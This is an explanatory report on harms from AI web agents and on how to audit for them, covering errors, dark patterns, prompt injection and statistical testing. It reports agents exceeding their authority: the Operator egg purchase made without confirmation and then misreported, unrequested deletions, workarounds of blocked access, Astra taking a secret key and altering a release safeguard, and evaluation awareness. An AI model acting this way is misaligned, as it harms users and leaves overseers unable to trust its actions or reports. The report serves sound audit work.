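# Harms from AI agents that act on the web, and how to audit for them

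## What web agents do and how they cause harm

A web agent is an AI system that carries out tasks on websites by reading pages, clicking, typing and submitting. People use web agents to compare products, fill in forms, book travel, manage email and buy things. Web agents run on the same kind of large language model as chatbots, but a chatbot returns text and waits for the next prompt. A user gives an agent a goal and the agent chooses what to do, as Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026) explain in *Designing Loyalty*, a Stanford University policy brief.

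That choice can go wrong when an agent makes a harmful mistake, is swayed by manipulative page design, falls for a scam, or accepts false information and passes it on. An audit is a documented check of an agent against stated criteria, done by someone accountable for the result. An audit of a web agent has to cover all four harms, and each needs different tests because they arise at different points in the agent's work.

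### The observe-and-act loop

A language model on its own only produces text. A scaffold, the software around the model, shows it the web page and turns its output into clicks and keystrokes. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) uses "scaffold" more broadly, for anything that organises calls to a model to pursue a goal, including extra prompts, memory and planning routines.

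When the user types an instruction, the scaffold sends it to the model along with standing instructions from the developer and a copy of the current page. The model picks one action, such as clicking a certain spot or typing a few words in a search box. The scaffold carries out the action, captures what is now on the screen, and sends it to the model with a record of the steps so far. The model then picks its next action. This continues until the model declares the task finished, asks the user something, refuses to continue, or reaches a limit. OpenAI set that limit at 400 steps for some tests of Operator, its first web agent.

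The copy of the page usually takes one of two forms. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) describes an agent that works from screenshots. (A system card is a developer's published report on the safety tests of a model or product.) Other scaffolds supply the HTML, the code from which the browser draws the page, often cut down to its text, links, buttons and form fields. HTML can contain text that human visitors never see, where an attacker can easily hide instructions. Agents that use screenshots can misread them. Operator tended to read long random strings off the screen instead of copying and pasting them, and it got characters wrong in strings such as Bitcoin wallet addresses.

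Some websites now give agents tools for acting on the site more directly. Shopify, whose software runs online shops, lets browser agents use such tools to change a shopper's checkout details and place the order once the buyer confirms, as Southern (2026) reported in *Shopify Extends WebMCP Into Checkout For Browser Agents*. An agent that shops this way may bypass the checkout page a person would see, so a test on that page would miss part of what the agent does.

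Scaffolds also change how well a model performs, sometimes by a lot. On ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning in unfamiliar situations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 66% with the test's standard scaffold and 99.9% with a better-equipped one (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*). ARC-AGI-3 is not a web task, but a web agent's test results also depend on both the model and its scaffold, so an auditor who tests the model without its scaffold, or with the wrong one, is testing a different product.

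### Where harm enters a purchase

Suppose a user asks a web agent to buy black running shoes in size 9 for less than $120. OpenAI used a shoe purchase as an example and broke it into searching for the shoes, going to the retailer's checkout page and paying. All four harms can occur during these steps.

The agent begins by searching, and the results include a review site full of invented test scores. If the agent believes the scores and uses them to pick a shoe, it has acted on misinformation, which is false information. If whoever wrote the scores meant to deceive, they are also disinformation. If the agent repeats the scores to the user when it explains its choice, it has spread them.

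The product page has a countdown clock and, below it, a pre-ticked box for a $15 protection plan. These are dark patterns, interface designs meant to steer people into choices they did not intend. Whether or not the agent notices the box, it moves on with the plan in the basket.

A scam is a deception that aims to get money, data or access from the victim. For example, a search result might lead to a counterfeit shop set up to collect card numbers. In prompt injection, an attack on the agent itself, someone plants text in a page, email or file that the agent treats as an instruction. For instance, an attacker could write a line in a customer review instructing any AI assistant to confirm the user's email password before ordering.

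Things can also go wrong without anyone being dishonest. The agent can order a European size 9, or two pairs, or send the parcel to an address the user left three years ago. An unwanted action counts as a serious error when it is hard to reverse or causes real loss. A non-refundable order might qualify, unlike a spelling mistake in a delivery note.

These causes can look identical to the user. An unexpected $15 on the card statement may come from a stray click, a box the retailer ticked in advance or a hidden instruction, and each needs a different fix. An auditor who checks only whether the shoes arrived will miss the charge. To catch it and identify its cause, the auditor needs a record of the pages the agent saw and the actions it took.

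### The user, the model and the website

OpenAI sorted the risks of Operator by which party is misaligned. The user may request something harmful, the model may make a harmful mistake (a loose sense of "misaligned"), or the website may be adversarial.

Serious errors come from the model. Dark patterns and most scams come from the website, though they do damage only if the model acts on them. Scams can also start with the user, and OpenAI's rules for Operator forbade people to use it to defraud or impersonate others. False information can come from all three. A website can publish it, a model can make it up or garble something true, and a user can ask an agent to post fifty fake reviews.

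The division works better for designing tests than for assigning blame, which it does poorly because most incidents need two parties. The auditor can measure how often the model errs by giving it ordinary requests on honest websites, where nothing else can explain a failure. Repeating those requests with only the page changed then shows how many more failures a hostile website causes. Testing for misuse requires separate runs with dishonest requests.

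It has two gaps that matter for an audit. In practice, the system card covers adversarial websites only as sources of prompt injection, and OpenAI reported tests against planted instructions but none against dark patterns. A dark pattern can be as simple as a pre-ticked box on a legitimate retailer's page, which contains no instruction, so a filter that looks for injected commands has nothing to detect.

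OpenAI's scheme also has no category for harm that comes from the company supplying the agent. Genasci Smith and colleagues give the example of Amazon's shopping agent, Alexa for Shopping, which can recommend and buy products while Amazon has advertising partners and products of its own to sell. Users aren't told how the agent weighs Amazon's and its partners' products against the alternatives. The example shows that Amazon has an incentive to steer users, but doesn't prove that the agent does so. Still, a purchase could serve the user badly even when the user and the shop are honest and the model is competent.

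### Why acting differs from answering

When a chatbot gives a wrong answer, someone still has to read it and act on it, and that person may catch the error. An agent can act before anyone checks its output. Chan and colleagues warn that agents may take several consequential actions in quick succession before any human notices, and that users who lack expertise in a task may not recognise a malfunction even when they look.

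Telling the agent to wait does not reliably solve this. In February 2026, a security researcher at Meta reported that her agent, which ran on the open-source software OpenClaw, deleted emails even though she had told it to suggest deletions and wait for her approval. Genasci Smith and colleagues describe the case as an example of an agent going beyond its user's intent. One incident can't establish how often this happens, but it shows why an instruction to ask first differs from a control that makes the agent ask. A confirmation, in which the agent pauses to seek approval before it acts, therefore needs a separate test.

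Some actions by web agents cannot be undone. If an agent buys the wrong shoes, most shops will accept a return, but a large transfer to the wrong person may be impossible to recover. To set its rules for Operator, OpenAI graded tasks and actions by how much harm they could do and how easily someone could reverse them, and it barred the agent from trading stocks. In a trial of 100 typical requests, before OpenAI added safeguards, Operator made 13 errors, five of which were to some degree irreversible or possibly severe.

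Errors also carry over from one step to the next, because each action affects the page the agent sees afterward. A wrong delivery address, for example, can pass through every later screen without looking odd. If an agent gets each step right with probability *p*, and mistakes are independent and never corrected, it completes *n* steps without a mistake with probability *p*ⁿ. At 99% per step, that is about 60% for a 50-step task and 37% for 100 steps. Agents do better than this when they notice and correct mistakes, as OpenAI trained Operator to do. They can do worse when one mistake leads to others, which happened often in OpenAI's tests on code and text editors, where the agent used up its remaining time repeatedly trying to fix them. Agents with memory can also carry false information from one task into another days later.

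This means an audit can't use short tasks as a stand-in for long ones. A low error rate on five-step tasks is weak evidence that an agent will fill out a ten-page form correctly.

### Which agents people use, and for what

Web agents already fill in forms of that length. Google's auto browse, which lets the Gemini model operate the Chrome browser, reached subscribers to the cheaper AI Plus plan in the United States and India in December 2026. McNeal (2026) reported in *Chrome's auto browse feature is coming to the cheaper AI Plus tier* that the Google executive who announced it had used the feature for a school lottery form of more than ten pages.

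The most heavily used consumer agent is probably Muse, which Meta launched in the United States in September 2026. It runs its own browser, fills in forms, books travel and makes payments. According to Meta, more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set it up by late October, and about a quarter of them used it on any given day.

The mix of agents on the web changes quickly. In August 2026, HUMAN Security, a company that sells bot detection, traced 40.7% of agent traffic on the websites it protects to Comet, a browser from the AI search company Perplexity. By October, Comet's share was 3.6%, while Muse had 59% and OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent had 15.9%, as Rijo (2026) reported in *AI agent traffic is now a two-company town*. Total agent traffic grew about eightfold between those months, so Comet's share fell mostly because other agents grew, though its own traffic also fell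 by roughly 30%.

Agents still mostly look things up. In the October figures, 85% of their requests went to product and search pages and 1.9% to checkout, though the number of checkout requests had roughly doubled in a month. *Only 1 in 500 Visitors Is an AI Agent (So Far)* (Packer, 2026) cites data from Microsoft's analytics service, Clarity, showing that 25% of agent sessions reached a checkout and 20% submitted a form. These figures are consistent with the October ones because a shopping session makes many requests and only the last few go to the checkout. Sessions are the better unit for judging how often users are exposed to a costly mistake.

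Agents still account for a small share of web activity. Of 9.8 million visitors over 30 days, Packer identified 0.2% as agents browsing for a person. Packer sells agent detection, so a low number is against his interest, but his few dozen customers are not a random sample of websites. Forlini also found in September that computer use by AI was not yet a mainstream part of most people's work.

Retailers differ in how they treat AI agents. QVC lets agents complete purchases, while Amazon blocks outside agents, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Knock. Retailers Decide How Wide to Open the Door* (2026). Auditors who want to test agents on live shopping sites may therefore be unable to use Amazon, the largest of these retailers.

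Developers also discontinue agent products and move their functions into others. OpenAI moved Operator's main functions into ChatGPT agent in July 2025, according to its *ChatGPT agent release notes* (2025). Its Atlas browser was scheduled to shut down on August 9, 2026, with the agent functions moving to ChatGPT and to Codex, the company's coding product, according to *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work*. A month before that date, OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Work, an agent that *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026) describes as able to act across a user's apps and files for hours. The Operator figures are useful as an example of how a developer tests an agent, but they don't indicate how often current agents fail.

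### Benchmarks, red-teaming, audits and certification

Developers and journalists use several words for testing as if they were interchangeable, and an audit report that blurs them is hard to judge.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. It is useful for comparison because anyone can run the same tasks on two agents, or on the same agent before and after an update. It cannot reveal failures that its tasks do not cover.

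In a red-team exercise, people attack a system to find ways it fails. For Operator, OpenAI brought in outside testers from twenty countries, some of whom built mock websites and emails so they could stage attacks without hurting anyone. Such exercises produce a collection of failures, but they don't measure how often failures occur in ordinary use, because the testers are deliberately trying to cause them.

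OpenAI collected 77 attempted prompt injections from its red-team sessions and used them to test a monitor, a separate program that pauses the agent when it detects a suspected attack. After new discoveries in one session, the company raised the share of attacks that the monitor caught from 79% to 99% in a day. The 99% covers only attacks OpenAI had already seen, so the monitor could miss a larger share of new ones.

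An audit may use benchmarks and red-teaming, but it also requires stated criteria and a named person or firm that answers for the conclusion. No one outside OpenAI answers for the conclusions in the Operator card. OpenAI chose the measures and published the results, and it notes in the card that the outside testers' participation is not an endorsement of its plans or policies.

Certification is a formal statement by a recognised body that a product meets a standard. It requires an existing standard and is usually based on an audit. An audit doesn't have to lead to a certificate, and a useful one may well produce a list of failures instead.

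For a web agent, the work of an audit breaks down into these steps:

1. Set the scope (which product and version, which scaffold, which tasks and websites) and measure serious errors on ordinary tasks.
2. Test the agent against dark patterns.
3. Test it against scams and prompt injection.
4. Test whether it believes or spreads false information.
5. Test the guardrails, meaning the safeguards that limit what the agent does, such as confirmations, supervision and spending limits.
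6. Settle who does the audit, what access they get and which records they keep.

Step 6 starts first, because someone has to appoint the auditor before testing begins. But the tests determine what access the auditor needs, so a client who signs the contract before working through them is likely to agree to too little access.

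## Setting the scope and measuring serious errors

Before an auditor can count errors, someone has to decide which system to run, which tasks to give it, and which errors to call serious. Each decision can change the result severalfold, so an audit report that leaves one out is hard to interpret.

### Bare model, unguarded agent or finished product

An auditor can test a web agent at three levels. The first is the bare model, run in whatever scaffold the auditor has available, to see what the model tends to do. The second is the unguarded agent, which has the developer's own scaffold but no confirmations, monitors or other guardrails. The third is the finished product that users get, with its guardrails in place.

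Results can differ widely between these levels. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes results for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on simulated office work. Without a confirmation policy (written instructions on when to stop and ask the user), Sol's rate of unauthorized transactions was 38.0%. With the policy, which is the default for users, the rate was 7.4%.

Auditors should base their verdict on the finished product, since that is what can hurt people. The agent is still worth testing without its guardrails, because the difference between the two results shows how much of the safety depends on them. Guardrails sometimes fail, and another company's product may have weaker ones. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), developers who build on the model can customize the confirmation policy, so two agents running on Sol may follow different rules about when to ask for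 confirmation.

Developers' published tests often don't cover the full product. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, covers one model sold with two levels of safeguards. The company names the version behind each result, but its tests for unwanted behavior focused on the model rather than on products such as the Claude app. For a browser test, it turned off protections that are always on in the product to see how the model performed without them. That is a sensible experiment for a developer, but it doesn't test the agent that people use.

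The advertised model may not handle every request either. When a safety filter is triggered, Fable 5.1 passes the request to an older model. In the same browser test, which contained many planted attacks, sessions fell back to Claude Opus 4.8 in 11% of attempts and to Claude Opus 5 in 5%. An auditor who calls one model directly would miss these fallbacks.

Auditors need to take the same care with version and settings. Gray Swan, a security testing firm, found that runs it had labeled "without thinking" for earlier Anthropic cards had used extended reasoning because a default had changed. Reasoning settings can affect error rates. OpenAI suspected that Sol overstepped more often partly because it was more persistent at the highest reasoning efforts, and found that the effect could be stronger when standing instructions stressed persistence.

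Changing the test can also change the measured error rate. Sol tried to get around a blocked command in 5% of runs in one OpenAI test, and in 7.3% after the company slightly updated that test. An audit record therefore needs the date and the versions of the model, scaffold, standing instructions, settings and test. If any of those versions changes, the old error rate may no longer apply to the current product.

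### Choosing the tasks

To estimate how often an agent fails in ordinary use, an auditor needs tasks typical of that use. For a product already on sale, the best source is a random sample of real requests with personal details removed. OpenAI had no real requests to sample before it launched Operator, so it wrote prompts like those it expected from users, such as requests to make purchases and manage email. Auditors without access to usage logs will have to do the same, and should state who chose the tasks and how.

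The sample should include requests for which the right outcome is no action, such as comparing prices or summarizing an inbox. If every shopping task ends in a purchase, the test cannot catch an agent that buys something when the user only wanted a price.

An audit should also include sequences of tasks, especially for agents that keep running. In September 2026 OpenAI introduced dots, always-on agents that run on Astra and have their own cloud computer and browser. To test them, OpenAI gave them an initial task, five or ten related tasks, and then a final one, often changing what the agent was allowed to do without telling it. The agent had to infer the new limits from business records, earlier decisions and common sense. Moderate violations, such as carrying information from one job into an unrelated one, appeared in 8.6% of samples with five related tasks and 19.7% with ten. OpenAI could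 not have measured these rates if it had reset the agent after each task. None of the samples contained a severe violation.

Deliberately hard tasks belong in a separate set. They are useful for exposing weaknesses, but mixing them with ordinary tasks gives an error rate that does not show how often the agent fails on either kind.

### Grading severity by loss and reversibility

The Operator test of January 2025 is a useful early baseline because OpenAI ran ordinary tasks and described the worst results. Of the 13 errors in those 100 tasks, eight were easy to reverse, which OpenAI took to mean within a few minutes. Judged on loss and reversibility, the other five differ a good deal:

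| Error | Possible loss | Can the user undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Email sent to the wrong recipient | Embarrassment, or exposure of private information | No |
| Email labels wrongly removed in bulk (two cases) | Hours of sorting | Partly, by hand |
| Medication reminder set for the wrong date | A missed dose | Yes, if the user notices in time |
| Wrong item in a food delivery order | A few dollars, or more if someone has an allergy | Rarely, once the food is on its way |

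The medication reminder is the hardest to classify. Correcting a date takes seconds, but the person relying on the reminder is the least likely to check it. An error is reversible in practice only if someone notices it in time, so the auditor should record how the user would learn of it.

A workable scale might have four grades of error. A *nuisance* costs nothing and takes minutes to fix. A *recoverable* error takes significant effort or a small fee to put right. A *serious* error causes a loss the user cannot fully recover, and a *severe* one does major damage to someone's money, health, work or privacy. Harm to people other than the user also counts. For example, an email sent to the wrong recipient may reveal something about a third person. The auditor should fix the scale before the first run and report the number of errors at each grade, since a single total would count a wrong sandwich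 order the same as a large misdirected transfer.

Developers' severity scales may measure something other than the amount of harm. OpenAI grades coding agents from 0 to 4. A 3 means behavior that a reasonable user would probably not anticipate and would strongly object to, and a 4 means that the behavior is part of a broader misaligned plan. An honest mistake that emptied a bank account would not reach 4.

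Developers mostly use another AI model to apply the grades, because they have thousands of runs to read. In two of OpenAI's tests of Astra with different time limits, the automated grader flagged one run in each as a violation, and human reviewers cleared both. Reviewing flagged runs catches false alarms like these, but people also have to read a random sample of the unflagged runs to find errors the grader missed.

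### The $31 eggs

Operator's 13 errors came from a model without safeguards, and OpenAI estimated that confirmations cut the risk by about 90%. The finished product still failed in February 2025. In an article reprinted by the NZ Herald, a Washington Post columnist described asking Operator where to get a dozen eggs delivered for the lowest price, and giving it an address. The columnist also logged it in to grocery delivery services, which gave it access to the credit cards saved there.

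Operator found eggs for $5.99 on a site called Mercato, which had a $20 minimum order. The columnist told Operator it could add more eggs to check the final price. Instead, it moved to Instacart, another delivery service, and the columnist walked away from the computer. A few minutes later, the columnist's credit card app sent a phone alert about a purchase.

Operator bought a dozen large white eggs for $13.19, more than twice the Mercato price. It also accepted a $7.99 delivery fee, $4 in service fees, a $3 priority fee, a $3 tip and a 25-cent bag fee, for a total of $31.43. It never asked for approval, although OpenAI's rules required confirmation before any purchase. Afterward it reported the total as $19.68. The columnist thought Instacart's checkout screen had probably obscured some of the fees.

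OpenAI said that Operator had made a mistake and fallen short of its safeguards, and that it was examining why the agent "occasionally doesn't send confirmations". The company promised stricter confirmation requirements and better detection of ambiguous requests. Permission to add eggs to a basket on one site may have been ambiguous in this way, but nobody outside the company could tell.

The loss in this case was minor. For an audit, it is more worrying that the user learned of the purchase from the card company and then got a wrong figure from the agent. An auditor who relied on the agent's closing message would have recorded a $19.68 order, so the test has to compare that message with the order confirmation and the card charge.

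### What 100 tasks can establish

One purchase shows that a failure is possible, but not how common it is. The Operator test gives a rate for serious errors, 5 in 100 tasks, though another 100 tasks of the same kind could easily have produced 3 or 8.

A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range of true rates that fit the result reasonably well. For five serious errors in 100 tasks, the exact binomial method gives a range of about 1.6% to 11.3%. At the lower rate, an agent would make five or more serious errors in 100 tasks only 2.5% of the time, and at the upper rate, it would make five or fewer only 2.5% of the time. Operator without its safeguards might have made a serious error as rarely as once in 60 tasks or as often as once in nine.

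A range this wide makes it hard to show improvement. If a new version made two serious errors in 100 tasks, its interval would be about 0.2% to 7.0%, which overlaps heavily with the old version's. A developer could truthfully report that serious errors had fallen by 60% even if the drop was due to chance.

Results with no failures also need an upper bound on the true failure rate. If that rate is *p*, the probability that an agent completes *n* independent runs without failing is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives a 95% upper confidence bound of about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 100 runs without a failure, the true rate could still be as high as 3%.

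This rule helps interpret one of the dots results. OpenAI sent the agents notifications that encouraged unsupported conclusions or inappropriate actions, and reported a misalignment rate of 0.00% across 151 tasks. The upper bound is about 2%, so 151 tasks are too few to justify reporting the rate to two decimal places.

In another test, OpenAI changed what the agent was allowed to do partway through a task, and it passed in 45 of 49 episodes. The failure rate of 8.2% has an interval of roughly 2% to 20%. The agent passed all 17 episodes in which the change was an explicit change of permission, but that still leaves an upper bound of 16%. (The 3/*n* shortcut runs slightly high for samples this small.)

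Auditors can also use the rule to plan how many runs they need. Showing with 95% confidence that an agent fails in fewer than 1% of tasks takes about 300 runs without a failure, and showing a rate below 0.1% takes about 3,000. A single failure raises the upper bound from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*, so it is sensible to plan for more runs than the minimum.

All of this assumes that runs are independent. Running ten tasks ten times each takes less work than writing 100 tasks, but an agent that misreads a page once will often misread it again. With *m* runs of each task and a correlation of *ρ* between runs of the same task, *n* total runs carry about as much information as *n*/(1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*) independent ones. If *ρ* is 0.5, those 100 runs are equivalent to about 18 independent runs. Repeated runs do show whether a given failure recurs, but they are a poor substitute for a wider range of tasks.

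### Destructive and unrequested actions in GPT-5.6

The tests in OpenAI's two 2026 cards are larger and harder than the Operator test of 100 ordinary web tasks, and none repeats its design. Many of them are on coding or office work.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 card includes a test for accidental destruction of data. The testers placed a user's changes and data where a model was likely to overwrite them. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.83 for avoiding overwrites, slightly worse than its predecessor, GPT-5.5, which scored 0.88. The cheaper GPT-5.6 models, Terra and Luna, scored 0.81 and 0.73.

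A model could earn a perfect avoidance score by doing nothing, so OpenAI also measured how often the model both avoided the damage and completed the task correctly. Sol and GPT-5.5 each did so in 44% of runs. For the same reason, an audit of a web agent should report the task success rate alongside serious errors.

OpenAI also looked for actions that went beyond what the user had asked. It took past internal coding sessions, cut each one off partway through, and had the new model, Sol, produce the next turn. Another model simulated the file and tool responses, so nothing real was at risk, and a monitor graded the result. Sol took severity-3 actions more often than GPT-5.5 did, although OpenAI described the absolute rate as low.

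One case from internal use shows what a severity-3 action can look like. A user authorized Sol to delete three virtual machines (simulated computers running on a server). Sol could not find them, so it picked three others without asking, stopped the programs running on them and forcibly removed working files. It later acknowledged that unsaved work on one machine may have been lost. It stopped after the user objected.

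Likewise, a web agent that cannot find the subscription a user wants to cancel might cancel a similar one. A test for this needs pages that lack the named item but include a plausible substitute.

### Astra in browsers and workplaces

OpenAI's tests of Astra come closer to web use. OpenAI placed the model in realistic applications for messaging, email, browsing, project management and sales, and counted unintended outcomes. The tasks were difficult on purpose, with ambiguous instructions, similar-looking items and complex permissions, but each had a safe way to finish. The main results, in percent, were:

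| Unintended outcome | Sol, no policy | Sol, with policy | Astra, no policy | Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 18.8 | 8.0 | 3.4 | 3.0 |
| Unauthorized transaction | 38.0 | 7.4 | 6.8 | 4.3 |
| Data sent where it should not go | 14.1 | 8.8 | 4.3 | 4.5 |
| Unauthorized message to an outsider | 12.9 | 8.4 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| Destructive action | 2.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Astra is more careful than Sol, but the size of its lead depends on whether the confirmation policy is applied. Astra's overall rate is about a fifth of Sol's without the policy and a little over a third with it, which is how users get the models. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists data loss among the harms that Astra is less likely to cause. For destructive actions, this holds only without the policy, because both models' rates round to zero with it.

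The policy also did not measurably reduce Astra's data leak rate, which went from 4.3% to 4.5%. It did not eliminate unauthorized transactions, the category closest to the egg purchase. OpenAI does not report task counts with these rates, so readers cannot calculate confidence intervals or tell whether the smaller differences are more than noise.

In a related test, OpenAI measured what the models did when an application refused them access or displayed a warning. In 64% of runs at maximum reasoning effort, Sol looked for another way to do the job, against the spirit of the restriction. Astra did so in 19%. Most of the situations were low-stakes, and OpenAI ran them without the controls that might have stopped the workaround. Still, a user who asks an agent to book something on a company account would probably want it to stop if it was refused access.

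OpenAI repeated its simulation of internal coding work for Astra on 54,218 tasks. Astra received 34 flags at severity 3 or above (0.063%), compared with 73 (0.135%) for Sol. The sample is large enough to distinguish the models, since the 95% intervals of about 0.04% to 0.09% for Astra and 0.11% to 0.17% for Sol do not overlap. In one flagged case, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and Astra took a secret access key from a running service and used it to read messages as that service. In another, Astra altered a safeguard that allowed software releases only from an approved branch, then tried to release from an unapproved one.

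The simulation was fairly realistic. When another model had to pick the real session from a pair, it chose the simulated one 42.6% of the time; random guessing would give 50%. But the tasks came from OpenAI's staff and involved code. OpenAI treats the result as a signal about internal use rather than a direct measure of safety for outside customers.

### Results from Anthropic

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, published in June, describes a test that suits web agents well. Testers gave a model a task on a computer screen after making the intended route impossible, for example by asking it to forward an email that did not exist. The right response was to report the problem, but an overeager model might write the missing email itself and send it. Mythos 5 did this kind of thing slightly more often than the two Claude models before it, whatever the standing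 instructions, though instructions that discouraged it lowered the rate.

A second Anthropic test started from internal coding sessions in which a Claude model had done something destructive without adequate permission, such as deleting files or changing a live database. The testers cut each session off just before the damage and let different models continue for up to eight actions. Mythos 5 was about as likely to act destructively as its predecessor, Mythos Preview, and both were more likely to do so than Opus 4.8. Mythos 5's destructive actions also tended to affect more, such as shared databases. Anthropic still described the behavior as rare and flagged 1–2% of sessions.

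Mythos Preview had itself looked like an improvement on another test, which measured destructive actions in live systems. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's findings on that model, gives its failure rate as 0.8%, compared with 25.0% for Opus 4.5 and 8.2% for Opus 4.6. This kind of error has not declined consistently from version to version, so an audit of one version is weak evidence about the next.

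Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1, released in September, ignored explicit constraints less often than earlier models. Monitoring of internal use caught it working around safety filters or broken permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of completions. This figure is not comparable to Astra's 0.063%. A completion is a single response from the model, and one task can take dozens. The companies also looked for different behavior with different monitors.

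*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*, a page for business customers, reports that Astra produced unintended outcomes 89% less often than Sol and 74.7% less often than Claude Fable 5.1 on OpenAI's internal benchmark for computer use. These are relative reductions for the hardest business scenarios, and the page doesn't give the underlying rates. The results in the Astra card work out to reductions from Sol of 82% without the confirmation policy and 63% with it, so the benchmark or its setup evidently differed. OpenAI also used the benchmark during Astra's training, so it is a less independent test of Astra than of Claude. An outside auditor could compare the two products more reliably than either developer by running both on new tasks.

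### Why failures on hard tests are not everyday rates

OpenAI built the unauthorized-transaction tasks as traps, so the 4.3% rate does not mean that Astra makes one in every 23 purchases without permission. In both of its cards, OpenAI warns that the error rates on other tests of difficult cases do not represent average use.

If *h* is the share of ordinary tasks that are as hard as the test, the everyday failure rate is *h* times the failure rate on hard tasks, plus (1 − *h*) times the failure rate on the rest. Suppose an agent fails on 4% of hard tasks and 0.01% of others. If one task in 200 is hard, the everyday rate is about 0.03%. If one in five is hard, it is about 0.8%, nearly 30 times as high. The hard test measures only the failure rate on hard tasks. The share of hard tasks has to come from usage logs, and the failure rate on the rest has to come from ordinary tasks.

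Comparisons between models also depend on which hard tasks the tester picks. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, points out that Astra's advantage over Sol is largest in tests related to a recent security incident. One of these tests gave the models a chance to cheat on a hacking exercise by attacking a planted target. Sol made a substantial attempt in 55.4% of cases and Astra in none. In the realistic work environments, the critique puts the gap at only two to three times. That matches the results with the confirmation policy, but without the policy the gap is over five times. The critique is a fair warning against generalizing from the most dramatic test.

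The way test tasks are selected can also favor one model over another. Anthropic found that a model is more likely to act destructively when it continues a session that the same model began. Tasks collected from one agent's past failures therefore tend to make that agent look worse than its rivals. To address this, Anthropic collected sessions from several models and averaged the results. An auditor who builds a test from customer complaints about one product has the same problem, and can likewise collect cases from several products and average the results.

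Hard tests may still understate the danger, because they may leave out the oddities of live websites and an agent may behave better when it suspects a test. In the simulated coding tasks, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI left out the tasks where either model showed this awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer severity-3 flags than Sol, so stated awareness does not explain its lead. The models may also have noticed they were being tested without saying so, which this check cannot detect.

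### How small rates add up

Once an auditor has an estimate of the everyday rate, it still has to mean something to the person reading the audit. An error rate of 0.1% per task sounds negligible, but people use agents repeatedly. If errors are independent, the chance of at least one serious error in *n* tasks is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Over a year, that gives:

| Serious errors per task | One task a week | One task a day | Five tasks a day |
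|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 93% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 41% | 97% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 5% | 31% | 84% |
| 0.01% | 0.5% | 4% | 17% |

At the rate Operator showed without its safeguards, someone who used it once a week would almost certainly have had a serious error within a year, and two or three on average. Even if an agent's error rate were 50 times lower, at 0.1%, someone who used it five times a day would still have an 84% chance of at least one serious error in a year.

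In practice, errors cluster among certain users, because some people have unusual accounts or ask for harder things. Clustering doesn't change the average number of errors, but it means fewer users experience them. An audit that reports only an average could miss that an agent works well for most people but badly for, say, those who shop in a second language.

According to Meta, about 2.5 million people were using its Muse agent on a given day in late October 2026. If each gave it one task and it made a serious error in 0.01% of tasks, it would make 250 serious errors a day across the whole product. The error rate is an assumption, but the example shows why a rate that one customer would accept may still concern a regulator or an insurer.

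Proving a rate that low takes about 30,000 runs without a serious error. Simulations can reach that size, as OpenAI's did, but a test on live websites where people check the orders almost certainly cannot. For the rarest errors, an auditor will need logs of real use, including refunds, complaints and actions that users reversed.

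## Testing agents against dark patterns

After measuring errors on websites without dark patterns, the auditor gives the agent similar requests on pages designed to steer it. Agents will encounter such pages in ordinary use. In 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission and consumer protection networks abroad found at least one possible dark pattern on nearly 76% of the websites and apps they examined, as Ersoy, Lee and colleagues (2026) note in *Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents*.

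### Six kinds of dark pattern

Researchers sort dark patterns in several ways. The six kinds below come from *DECEPTICON* (Cuvin, Zhu and Yang, 2025), which adapted them from earlier work on shopping websites.

| Kind | How it works | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sneaking | The site adds a cost, product or commitment without clear consent | A florist's basket already holds a vase the customer never chose |
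| Urgency | The site invents a deadline or a shortage | A countdown beside a hotel room restarts whenever the page reloads |
| Misdirection | Wording or layout pushes one option and obscures another | A privacy question uses a double negative, so "yes" permits data sharing |
| Social proof | The site cites what other customers supposedly did | An insurance offer claims that 99% of buyers accept it |
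| Obstruction | The site makes an unwelcome choice needlessly hard | A subscription takes one click to start and a phone call to cancel |
| Forced action | The site presents an unrelated step as a condition of continuing | A shop seems to require an account, though a faint link allows guest checkout |

Cuvin and colleagues define a dark pattern as a manipulative, intentional design that is part of the page itself. This excludes accidentally confusing forms, phishing emails, and ordinary advertising. But an auditor can rarely prove what a designer intended, and an unwanted $15 charge costs the user the same whether or not the designer meant to cause it, so testing how the design affects the agent is more practical than trying to establish intent.

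Labels for dark patterns vary between studies. A pre-ticked box counts as "sneaking" in one, "preselection" in another and "bad defaults" in a third. Two studies may also use the same label for quite different pages, which matters a great deal for social proof.

### Building a test

Suppose the user asks for a bouquet of flowers for less than $30. A test based on this request needs four parts:

1. The *task*, which is the request as the user would word it.
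2. The *goal state*, which is an order confirmation for the cheapest bouquet that qualifies.
3. The *pattern*, here a vase that the shop has already put in the basket, with a button that removes it.
4. The *control page*, which is the same shop without the vase.

The remove button has to work, because if the agent can't order flowers without the vase, the test doesn't measure its ability to resist. The request also has to make the vase clearly unwanted. Cuvin and colleagues reason that someone who asks only for a bouquet doesn't want to pay for a vase, which seems fair. It is harder to tell what the user wanted when the request is for "the best" product and the pattern promotes a particular one.

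The control page shows whether the agent can do the task and whether the pattern changes its behavior. On DECEPTICON's control pages, every agent completed at least 98.7% of tasks, and none took the action the pattern was meant to cause. *When Charts Deceive Web Agents* (2026) describes a benchmark that uses the same pairing for charts, with a clean and a misleading version of each chart and everything else the same.

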